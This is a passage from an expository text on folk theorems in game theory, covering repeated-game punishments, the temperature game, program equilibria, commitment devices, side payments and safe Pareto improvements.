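Yet the payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium is at least 1/4, however patient the players are. In any round, at least two of the three players choose A with probability at least 1/2, or at least two choose it with probability at most 1/2. In the first case, the third player can choose A and match them both with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the second, the third player can do the same by choosing B. So under any plan, some player can get at least 1/4 immediately in every round.

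Let *m* be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the equilibrium that pays *m*, the player who can get 1/4 in the first round could take it, and would then receive at least *m* on average afterward, since whatever follows is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For this not to be profitable,

$$m\ge(1-\delta)\tfrac14+\delta m,$$

which gives *m* ≥ 1/4. (If there is no exact minimum, the same argument works with equilibria that come arbitrarily close to it.) The players get exactly 1/4 in the one-shot equilibrium where all three toss fair coins.

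Patient players can still get 0.1 in a Nash equilibrium by threatening a deviator with 0 forever. Subgame perfection rules this out because the punishers get the same payoff as the deviator, so any reward for punishing would also reward the deviator. The set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs also changes abruptly when discounting is removed, from containing no payoffs between 0 and 1/4 even at δ = 0.999999 to containing all of them.

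This game is an extreme case, with all the payoffs on a single line. Abreu and colleagues replace full dimensionality with a condition based on what the proof needs, that no two players have equivalent payoffs. When player *j* is supposed to help punish player *i*, the players must be able to make *j* worse off for refusing than for helping. They can do this if each player has an assigned outcome that he likes less than any of the outcomes assigned to the others. Punishing *i* leads to *i*'s outcome, while refusing leads to *j*'s, which *j* likes less. Each comparison involves only the original deviator and one possible shirker, so the players don't need to be able to adjust everyone's payoffs separately.

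Suppose three players always divide a fixed total. Any two shares determine the third, so the players' payoffs have only two dimensions and the game fails Fudenberg and Maskin's condition. The folk theorem still holds because no two players have equivalent payoffs.

Abreu and colleagues also show that their condition is necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. If several players can be held to those payoffs together, the theorem may still hold even if they have identical interests. In the matching game, any two players can be held to 0 together. For example, if players 1 and 2 choose A and player 3 chooses B, neither player 1 nor player 2 can produce a match. But player 3 can by switching to A, so all three players cannot be held to 0 at the same time.

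For games with equivalent payoffs, Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, replaces the minimax value with what he calls the effective minimax. The ordinary minimax asks how little player *i* gets when only *i* can reply. Wen's version lets any player whose payoffs are equivalent to *i*'s do the replying:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{j\in I(i)}\ \max_{a_j}\ u_i(a_j,a_{-j}),$$

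where *I*(*i*) contains *i* and everyone with equivalent payoffs. In the matching game, with randomizing allowed, this is 1/4. Abreu and colleagues summarize the result: patient players can get a feasible payoff list in subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it gives everyone more than the effective minimax. Wen (2002), in *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games*, extends the idea to stage games in which the players don't all move at once.

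### The worst credible punishment

These proofs all build particular punishments. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) instead asks which paths of play at least one punishment could support when players use pure strategies and have a given δ.

Let $w_i$ be player *i*'s payoff in the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for *i*. Abreu proves that such an equilibrium exists for each player (provided there are any pure subgame-perfect equilibria). Now take any path of play. In round *t*, let $u_i^t$ be what the path pays player *i*, $d_i^t$ the most *i* could get by deviating in that round, and $V_i^{t+1}$ the average payoff from following the path afterward. Some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the path exactly when, for every player and every round,

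$$(1-\delta)\,u_i^t+\delta V_i^{t+1}\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,d_i^t+\delta w_i.$$

The condition is necessary because play after a deviation must be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and no such equilibrium gives *i* a payoff below $w_i$. It is sufficient because the players can respond to any deviation by *i* with the equilibrium that gives *i* exactly $w_i$. This is the inequality from the two-stage game, with the repeated game itself as the second stage. It is also the weak test in its purest form, since the only punishment that matters for each player is that player's worst equilibrium.

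A strategy profile can specify a different response to every history. Abreu shows that *n* players can support any subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome with at most *n* + 1 paths: the intended path and one punishment path for each player. A player's punishment can be the same whether the deviation was small or large. If a player deviates from their own punishment, the others restart it.

### The temperature game

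The blogger jessicata devised a 100-player game to illustrate the reach of these threats in the post *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*. In each round, every player sets a dial to a number between 30 and 100. The temperature for everyone, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the 100 numbers, and each player's payoff is minus the temperature.

A player who turns their dial down by one degree cools the room by 0.01 degrees, whatever the others do. So in the one-shot game everyone chooses 30, which is also the best outcome for all of them. The other 99 players can hurt a player most by setting their dials to 100. The player's best reply is still 30, which makes the temperature (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3, so the minimax payoff is −99.3.

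Everyone setting the dial to 99 pays each player −99, which is slightly better than that. Suppose the players agree to choose 99, and to choose 100 forever if anyone ever departs from it. A player who switches to 30 gets one round at (99 × 99 + 30)/100 = 98.31 degrees. After that, the others are at 100, and the best the deviator can do is to stay at 30 and suffer 99.3. Deviating is unprofitable if

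$$99\le(1-\delta)\,98.31+\delta\,99.3,$$

which means δ must be at least 0.69/0.99, or about 0.70. For players that patient, everyone at 99 is a Nash equilibrium.

This strategy profile is not subgame perfect. Once the permanent punishment has begun, a player who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.7 degrees in every round and cannot be punished any further, so no player has a reason to keep choosing 100.

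A shorter punishment solves the problem. After any deviation, everyone, including the deviator, chooses 100 for one round and then returns to 99. If anyone deviates in the punishment round, everyone repeats it. With discounting, we can test for subgame perfection just by checking that nobody can gain by deviating once and then going back to the strategy.

| | This round | Next round | Condition for complying |
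|---|---|---|---|
| At 99, comply | 99 | 99 | |
| At 99, switch to 30 | 98.31 | 100 | δ ≥ 0.69 |
| At 100, comply | 100 | 99 | |
| At 100, switch to 30 | 99.3 | 100 | δ ≥ 0.70 |

From the third round on, the temperature is 99 in every case. Switching to 30 lowers the current temperature by 0.69 degrees on the path or 0.7 degrees during a punishment, but raises the next round's temperature by one degree. The strategies are therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.7.

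A commenter on *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* argued that this was impossible because nobody has an incentive to punish someone who chooses 30. The commenter added that a rule of punishing non-punishers can't create one, because a player can always keep the temperature down to 99.3 degrees. A player can indeed guarantee that limit, but it applies to their average over the whole future, and a single round can be hotter. At δ = 0.7, a player who goes along with the punishment averages 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 99 = 99.3 degrees, the same as resisting forever. With more patience, going along is strictly better. The player accepts 100 for one round because resisting delays the return to 99.

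*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* raises a different objection. If one player sets the dial to 30 and never changes it, the punishment never ends, so the others might as well choose 30 too. This is correct if they know that the player will never return to the strategy. But subgame perfection assumes that everyone expects everyone else to follow the strategy from now on, even a player who has just deviated fifty times in a row. One can reasonably think this expectation is foolish, but that is an objection to the equilibrium concept, which the strategies do satisfy. The post also sketches a version meant to withstand up to *m* stubborn players, with *m* below about 30. The agreed setting starts at 99 − *m* and rises by a degree for each player who deviated in the previous round.

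Although all 100 players have identical payoffs, the game doesn't contradict the theorem about shared interests, because here, unlike in the matching game, the players can all be punished together. When every dial is at 100, a player can get at most −99.3 by deviating, so the effective minimax is the same as the ordinary one. By Wen's theorem, patient players can sustain any feasible temperature below 99.3. The one-round punishment supports a common setting of *x* degrees whenever δ is at least 0.7/(100 − *x*). A setting of 99.2 requires a δ of at least 0.875, while a setting of 50 requires only 0.014.

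None of this means people or machines would end up at 99 degrees. Another commenter simulated agents that could always play 30, always play 100, play at random, or play 99 with the threat of punishment. The agents occasionally switched strategies, favoring those that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent was playing 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with randomly chosen strategies, so the simulation doesn't show whether a group that already expected the punishment would move away from 99.

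### Fewer threats, nearly the same payoffs

In both the temperature game and the fighting game, subgame perfection rules out the permanent threat, but another threat supports the same outcome. The folk theorem explains why this happens so often. A credible punishment has to be an equilibrium of the repeated game, and when players are patient there are a great many equilibria. Some of them hold a given player's payoff very close to the minimax value, so a rational threat can deter almost anything that an irrational one could.

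Tit-for-tat shows that subgame perfection does rule out some strategies. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma here, suppose player 2 defects once. Under tit-for-tat, the players then take turns defecting, and player 1 averages (3 − δ)/(1 + δ), starting with a payoff of 3 from retaliating. If player 1 forgave the defection instead, mutual cooperation would resume and player 1 would average 2. Forgiving is better if δ is above 1/3, so the threat to retaliate isn't credible. If δ is below 1/3, tit-for-tat can't deter the first defection. It is therefore subgame perfect only if δ is exactly 1/3. Rasmusen makes the same point with other payoffs, for which tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. Yet the threat of permanent defection can sustain permanent cooperation, the outcome tit-for-tat was meant to produce, whenever δ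 is at least 1/3.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) show in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* that whenever the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium applies, the sets of Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs become equal in the limit as δ approaches 1. Under further conditions, the two sets are identical for every δ above some threshold below 1, and the paper shows how to compute that threshold. The matching game is one of the exceptions, where subgame perfection removes the payoffs below 1/4.

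### What an observer could rule out

Folk theorems describe average payoffs over an infinite future, which nobody observes. Rasmusen points out that an observer can conclude almost nothing from watching a limited number of rounds. If the players are patient enough, any sequence of actions over any finite number of rounds is consistent with some subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if a player gets less than the minimax value in some of those rounds.

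The proof uses two equilibria of the repeated game, one of which every player prefers to the other. The players follow the observed sequence until it ends, then move to the better equilibrium. If anyone departs from the sequence, everyone moves immediately to the worse equilibrium and stays there. A patient player would lose more from this afterward than they could gain by departing during the finite sequence.

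Suitable equilibria are guaranteed to exist if the game meets the dimension condition, or if the modeler can directly find an equilibrium that repeats the same actions in every round and, for each player, another such equilibrium that this player likes less. The second condition covers some games that fail the first. In one of Rasmusen's examples, all players choose a number between 0 and 1, and each gets that number if they all choose the same one and nothing otherwise. The payoffs have only one dimension, but everyone choosing 0.8 and everyone choosing 0.3 are both equilibria, and all the players prefer the first.

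Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, player 1 cooperates for the first ten rounds while player 2 defects. This can be the opening of an equilibrium, even though player 1 receives −1 in each of these rounds and could have had at least 0 by defecting. In that equilibrium, both players cooperate forever from round 11, and both defect forever if either departs from the plan. At the start, player 1 expects $-(1-\delta^{10})+2\delta^{10}$ from complying and 0 from defecting, so complying is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.896. If the opening lasts a hundred rounds instead of ten, δ must be at least 0.989.

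Rasmusen concludes that some models of repeated interaction have no observable implications. Someone who uses such a model to explain behavior has to show that the behavior is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and also explain why the players would settle on that equilibrium rather than one of the many others.

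## Folk theorems when players commit before they play

In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds, so punishment works only if they are patient and expect to meet again. Neither condition is needed if players bind themselves before a single play of the game and each player's commitment can depend on the others' commitments, because the punishment can then take effect in the same play as the deviation.

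### Programs that read each other's code

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), every player submits a computer program. Each program can read the text of all the others and outputs a strategy, possibly mixed, for its player. The players then play the game once with those strategies. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

For the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

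> If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two texts match, so both players cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0. The deviator can't get the 3 from defecting against a cooperator, because the other program responds to the deviation before anyone acts. In the repeated game, that one-time gain is why cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/3. With programs, the players only need a target that gives each of them at least the minimax value.

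The version for any number of players includes a list of everyone's part in the target, and everyone's part in holding each possible deviator to the minimax value. It works as follows:

1. Check the other players' programs in order. If player *i*'s program differs from this one, play the part assigned for punishing *i*, and stop.
2. If all the programs match, play the part assigned for the target.

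All the players submit the same text, and each player's copy looks up the parts for that player. Tennenholtz proves that payoffs are program equilibrium payoffs exactly when the players can produce them by randomizing *independently* in one play and every player gets at least their minimax value.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can reach every point of the kite even when they randomize independently, each cooperating with a chosen probability. Program equilibria therefore cover the whole four-sided region, including the corner at (8/3, 0).

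The threats don't have to be credible in the usual sense. In the fighting game of the previous section, holding a player to 0 means fighting a peaceful opponent for a payoff of −2. Nobody would do that voluntarily, but a program submitted in advance will carry it out. The players can therefore get 0.1 each in a single play by submitting matching programs that fight each other with probability about 0.26 and always fight an opponent whose program differs.

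Subgame perfection rules out no equilibria here, because the players have no decisions left to make once they have submitted their programs. There is no continuation equilibrium to select, and the weak and strong tests are equivalent. There are many equilibria because the players can write many different programs, and their programs can match on almost any target. Both players submitting "always defect" is also an equilibrium.

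### Adding a joint lottery

Independent randomizing does restrict the payoffs in other games. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give this example:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee a payoff of 2 by fighting. If a coin toss decides who fights and who relinquishes, each expects 5. But if each player independently fights with probability *f*, each expects 2*f*² + 10*f*(1 − *f*), which reaches its maximum of 3 1/8 at *f* = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same payoffs, 3 1/8 and 5, for a variant in which a player who fights must also choose between two styles of fighting.

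Their own theorem reaches the 5. Each of two players chooses a commitment device, which is any rule that selects an action in response to the other player's device. In the construction behind the theorem, a device has three parts:

- a lottery over the outcomes of the game,
- a number between 0 and 1,
- a fallback action.

If both players name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw an outcome. For example, the lottery might have player 1 fight and player 2 relinquish if the result is below 1/2, and the reverse otherwise. If the players submit 0.80 and 0.47, the sum is 1.27, the result is 0.27, and player 1 fights. If the players name different lotteries, each plays the fallback action.

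In equilibrium, each player picks the number uniformly at random and draws the fallback from the mixed strategy that minimaxes the opponent. Neither player can bias the lottery, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another uniformly random number. A player who names a different lottery faces the opponent's minimax strategy.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any finite two-player game, a single set of devices has equilibria that yield every individually rational payoff pair the players could get with a joint lottery. These are the same payoffs as in the repeated-game theorem, including those on the boundary. The set of devices is infinite, but a finite one is enough for all lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*. Commitment is voluntary, since a player can simply choose an action instead, and the other player's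 device can't respond to which action it is. With more than two players, the punishers can use the same technique to coordinate their randomizing, which may push a deviator's payoff below the ordinary minimax value.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two retailers each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it selects. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information. The equilibrium payoffs are then those that are feasible, give players no reason to misrepresent what they know, and are individually rational for each player given that knowledge.

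### Programs that simulate each other

Comparing texts is a fragile way to cooperate, because both players defect if one adds a space to the program. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems, whose programs may have to differ because the funds support different causes.

A program can instead simulate the other program. If both programs start this way, neither finishes, because each needs the other's result first. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1, and both players cooperate.

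Suppose that in our prisoner's dilemma, one player instead submits a program that defects with probability *r*. This raises the deviator's average payoff by *r*. But the simulation shows a defection with probability *r*, so the other player defects with probability (1 − ε)*r*, which lowers that payoff by 3(1 − ε)*r*. The deviator therefore gains nothing overall as long as ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld likens the simulating program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. The two programs' texts no longer have to match, since only their behavior matters.

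With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and if ε is small the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this problem by having the programs simulate a repeated game. All the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, and they use it as follows:

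1. Draw the number of rounds that have supposedly taken place already. The count stops at each step with probability ε.
2. Work out what every program would have done in each of those rounds, by running it with an earlier starting point.
3. Respond to the resulting history as a strategy for the repeated game would.

A program at an earlier point has fewer rounds to simulate, so the process ends. It also cannot distinguish a simulation from the real play, just as players in a repeated game with a random ending don't know which round is the last. The probability of continuing, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor. Cooper and colleagues use this parallel to prove a folk theorem, which states that any payoffs that are feasible with a joint lottery and strictly above the minimax values result from some program equilibrium. The programs must store their simulation results, because otherwise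 the expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs support fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get 0. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. If only one hires a lawyer, the outcome is the same as if that pirate had cooperated, so one lawyer doesn't protect against a defector.

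Two pirates can hold the third to 9, so 10 each is individually rational, and with shared randomness it is an equilibrium outcome. Now suppose the programs draw their random numbers separately, and pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It makes this choice once for all the simulated rounds, so simulating more of them doesn't improve the chance of catching it. The other two programs each detect the defection with probability of at most 3/4, and they do so independently. If both respond by hiring a lawyer, the result is as follows:

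- With probability 9/16, both hire a lawyer and pirate 1 gets 9.
- With probability 7/16, at most one does. Pirate 1 then gets 14 after defecting and 10 after cooperating, an average of 13.

The overall average is 10.75, which is better than 10. If the other two defect as a punishment instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments does no better. The threat fails because the two punishers must act together and can't coordinate on when.

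The difficulty disappears if each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. For these games, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for payoffs strictly above the minimax values that independent randomizing can produce. They also prove that without shared randomness, even more general simulation-based programs can't reach every payoff covered by Tennenholtz's theorem in some games. Exactly which payoffs these programs can reach is an open question.

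### Promising to pay

Players may also be able to promise payments that depend on what everyone does. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player promises to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator now gives a payoff of 3 − 1 = 2, the same as cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found that players can't always reach an efficient outcome through promises like this, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and writing the contracts costs nothing. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers each choose whether to go straight or swerve.

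| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total is 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. But player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 in that case, which changes the payoffs there to −19 and 22. If player 2 promises nothing, player 1 is now better off going straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 swerves. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Player 1 never has to pay the 20 and benefits from the promise only because it rules out player 1's own swerving.

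Geffner and colleagues restore efficiency by limiting how much the players can promise at a time. In each round, the players simultaneously promise payments for each outcome, up to a fixed cap. They can promise to pay one another or to destroy some of their own payoff. The promises are public and binding. The players then vote on whether to continue, and if anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

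Their main example is this game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Player 2 does better with A whatever player 1 does, so the only equilibrium is (A, A), which gives each player 0. The outcome (B, B) has a total payoff of 7, and both players would gain from it if player 1 compensated player 2.

With unlimited promises in a single round, player 1 can take nearly everything. For example, player 1 could promise to pay player 2 1.5 at (B, B) and 2.5 if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. B is then better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, because it pays 0.5 instead of 0 against A, and −1.5 instead of −2 against B. The only equilibrium is now (B, B), where player 1 gets 8.5 and player 2 gets −1.5. The promise of 2.5 has eliminated (A, A), the one equilibrium that player 2 could have used as a threat.

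A cap of 1 per round prevents this. The players can now follow a plan in which player 1 promises 1 more at (B, B) in each of six rounds, changing the payoffs there step by step:

(10, −3) → (9, −2) → (8, −1) → (7, 0) → (6, 1) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

They then stop and play (B, B). If either player departs from the plan while they are making promises, they stop at once and play (A, A). This threat is always available, because a player who leaves (A, A) alone loses 2, and no deviation under a cap of 1 can make leaving profitable. Deviating therefore gives a payoff of 0, while following the plan gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 3, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

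This equilibrium passes the weak test but fails the strong one. If player 1 withholds the sixth payment, the payoffs at (B, B) are 5 and 2, and both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria of the game that follows. If the players then play (B, B), player 1 gets 5 instead of 4 and so gains from the deviation. Both players would also prefer (B, B) to the punishment at that point.

How confident player 1 must be that the punishment will follow depends on which payment is withheld. If player 1 expects (A, A) with some probability and (B, B) otherwise, that probability must be at least as high as in this table:

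| Payment withheld | Payoffs at (B, B) | Probability of (A, A) needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, −3 | None: (B, B) is not an equilibrium |
| Second | 9, −2 | 5/9 |
| Third | 8, −1 | 1/2 |
| Fourth | 7, 0 | 3/7 |
| Fifth | 6, 1 | 1/3 |
| Sixth | 5, 2 | 1/5 |

Geffner and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium, which roughly means one that shifts only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. If a division of the game's highest total payoff gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, then for some small enough cap, the game with staged promises has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that division. In the example, the players could therefore divide the 7 as 6.9 and 0.1, or as 0.1 and 6.9. Under similar conditions, players who can only destroy their own payoffs can reach any outcome that everyone strictly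 prefers to the original equilibrium.

The small steps work only if the punishment equilibrium survives them. Geffner and colleagues give a game in which it doesn't:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

The players would like to move from (A, A) to (C, C), which has the highest total payoff. But at (A, A), each player gets 5 whether they play A or switch to B. Player 1 can promise to destroy a tiny part of player 1's own payoff at (A, A), and to pay player 2 a tiny amount if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. At least one player then always prefers B, and the only equilibrium is (B, B), which gives player 1 at least 9 and player 2 about 2 instead of 5. Player 1 therefore has no reason to help reach (C, C). If (A, A) gave each player 5.5,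 no tiny promise could stop it from being an equilibrium, and the players could use it as a threat to reach (C, C).

Geffner and colleagues also consider a simpler arrangement in which any player can cancel all the promises before play begins. Player 1 promises 6 at once, and if the promise is smaller, both players cancel and play (A, A). Geffner and colleagues regard the power to cancel as unrealistic because it lets players nullify one another's binding contracts.

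### Which outcome to agree on

Commitment theorems show that many agreements are possible, but not which one the players should make. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, since both players must sign the same contract, but they expect that players could usually coordinate through ordinary conversation.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) doubt that talking is enough when players disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In Chicken, each driver may expect to go straight while the other swerves. Each would then expect to do worse by agreeing to a coin toss over who swerves. Drivers may also claim to expect this, sincerely or not, to get a better deal.

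Players in program games can still fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time to meet. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, slot 3 gives 1 each, and failing to agree gives 0 each. Each person thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that insists on a slot, so both submit programs that insist on their own favorite, and they don't meet. Each has chosen the best program given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

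Players can get around such disagreements with a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the players would have played the original game. The players commit to replacing that game with one that has the same strategic structure and better payoffs, without agreeing on an outcome.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third action, Concede.

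| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve | Player 2: Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects player 2 to concede. Yet conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8. The players can make use of this by playing a token game. Each secretly writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to what they will do for each pair of words:

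| Words written (player 1, player 2) | What the players do | Payoffs | Original payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve, Dare | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare, Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

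Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This is higher than *v* when *v* is below 5 and equal to it when *v* is 5, so no outcome gets worse for anyone. A player who is certain of winning with Dare still gets 5 after accepting the token game. The mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6, remains an equilibrium in the token game, and each player's expected payoff from it rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

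### What the guarantee assumes

The players must be able to make binding commitments about what follows each pair of words, and to transfer payoffs without loss. The argument also needs two assumptions about behavior, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, set out in a paper on token games without payments:

- Players never use a strictly dominated action, which is one that always pays less than some other action. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play the game.
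- Suppose two games have no strictly dominated actions, and differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured. Then players choose corresponding actions in both.

Changing the scale means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant, as in 0.5*v* + 2.5. This leaves the player's preferences among gambles unchanged, so the rescaled game has the same best responses and equilibria as the original.

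The second assumption also requires the players to select the same equilibrium, or make the same mistakes, in both games, which is the part most open to doubt. If both drivers would have swerved for fear of the −9, but both dare when the payoff from a crash is only −2, each gets −2 instead of 3. Players who care only about expected payoffs have no reason to be bolder when the loss is smaller, since the gains from daring have shrunk in the same proportion, but real players may not reason that way.

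### When a safe improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper works out which games have safe improvements of this kind. First remove the strictly dominated actions repeatedly, until none are left. With payments between the players, a token game can improve on what remains in exactly two cases:

- No remaining outcome has the highest total payoff of the original game. Chicken with Concede is an example, with a highest remaining total of 6 against 8.
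- Some remaining outcomes do have the highest total, but one player gets the same payoff in all of them. This payoff is either the highest or the lowest that player can get in the remaining game, and the player has at least one other possible payoff.

The second condition is needed because payoffs can't change at an outcome that already has the highest total, where raising one player's payoff would lower another's. The rule that converts a player's old payoffs into new ones is linear, so if it leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. If it leaves only one unchanged, it lowers payoffs on one side of that point, so the player must have no payoffs on that side.

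When players can destroy payoffs but can't transfer them, there are two cases in which a two-player game has a token game that improves on every remaining outcome in step. In the first, no remaining outcome is Pareto optimal in the original game. In the second, exactly one remaining payoff pair is Pareto optimal, and it gives some player their highest remaining payoff, where that player also has a lower remaining payoff.

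Ordinary Chicken, without Concede, has no safe improvement through payments alone. Every outcome except the crash gives the players a total of 6, but they divide it differently in each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest involving an outside bettor. The players commit to an outcome with a total of 6 whatever words they write, then use payments to give each player what those words would have earned in the original game. If both write Dare, the surplus of 6 − (−18) = 24 goes to the bettor, who buys the right to it in advance. The players share the price. If each player dares with probability 1/6, the right has an expected value of 24/36 = 2/3, and a bettor who pays that much raises the players' expected total from 16/3 to 6.

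This works for almost any game, provided the bettor thinks every remaining outcome is possible and will pay something for any chance of a surplus. The exceptions are games in which all the remaining outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher total. If the bettor pays the full expected value, the players' expected total under the bettor's probabilities equals the highest total in the game. The sale must not affect how the players play, so they can't make other commitments beforehand, the bettor can't influence them, and the price stays hidden until afterward.

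### Tests on random games

In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often safe improvements exist. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared token games with two other kinds of commitment. In one, the players agree on a single outcome or lottery that is at least as good for everyone as anything that could have happened. In the other, the players send delegates who are told to pursue different payoffs from the players' own.

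| Commitment | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Single agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Delegates with altered payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Delegates with altered payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, destroying payoffs | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

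Payments make safe token games about five times as common, but most of the increase comes from games in which only one player can gain. These make up 71% of the games with a safe improvement through token games with payments. The other player loses nothing but has no reason to take part. Random payoffs may also be a poor guide to the games people face, where outcomes tend to follow some pattern.

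A game can have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which one to use. Payments make disagreement more likely because they let the players divide the gains in many ways. With token games and payments, the players want different improvements in 8.4% of all random games, compared with 3.2% without payments. The players therefore face the problem of choosing among agreements again, but they have less to lose if they fail to agree, because they can still play the original game.

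DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for program games. Each player submits a default program and a rule that replaces inefficient outcomes with better ones. If the two rules lead to the same replacement, the programs carry it out, and otherwise they follow their defaults. Suppose the players are confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that some further assumptions about their beliefs hold. Then no player has a reason to refuse a replacement that gives everyone the least they would get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and the least either person gets from them is 1. Two people who would have insisted on different slots can therefore meet in slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that this is the most their approach can guarantee, because players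 with sufficiently optimistic beliefs may still fail to agree on anything better.

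## Requiring that a deviation fail in every continuation equilibrium

A threat deters only players who expect it to be carried out, so optimistic players can undermine a threat as well as an agreement. The strong test, as Han uses it, allows for this because a plan passes only if a deviation would be unprofitable whichever continuation equilibrium followed.

In the two-stage setting, a player gets $u$ and then $v$ by following the plan, or at most $d$ in the first stage by departing from it, and $V$ is again the set of second-stage equilibrium payoffs. A plan passes the strong test if, for every player,

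$$u+v\;\ge\;d+\max V.$$

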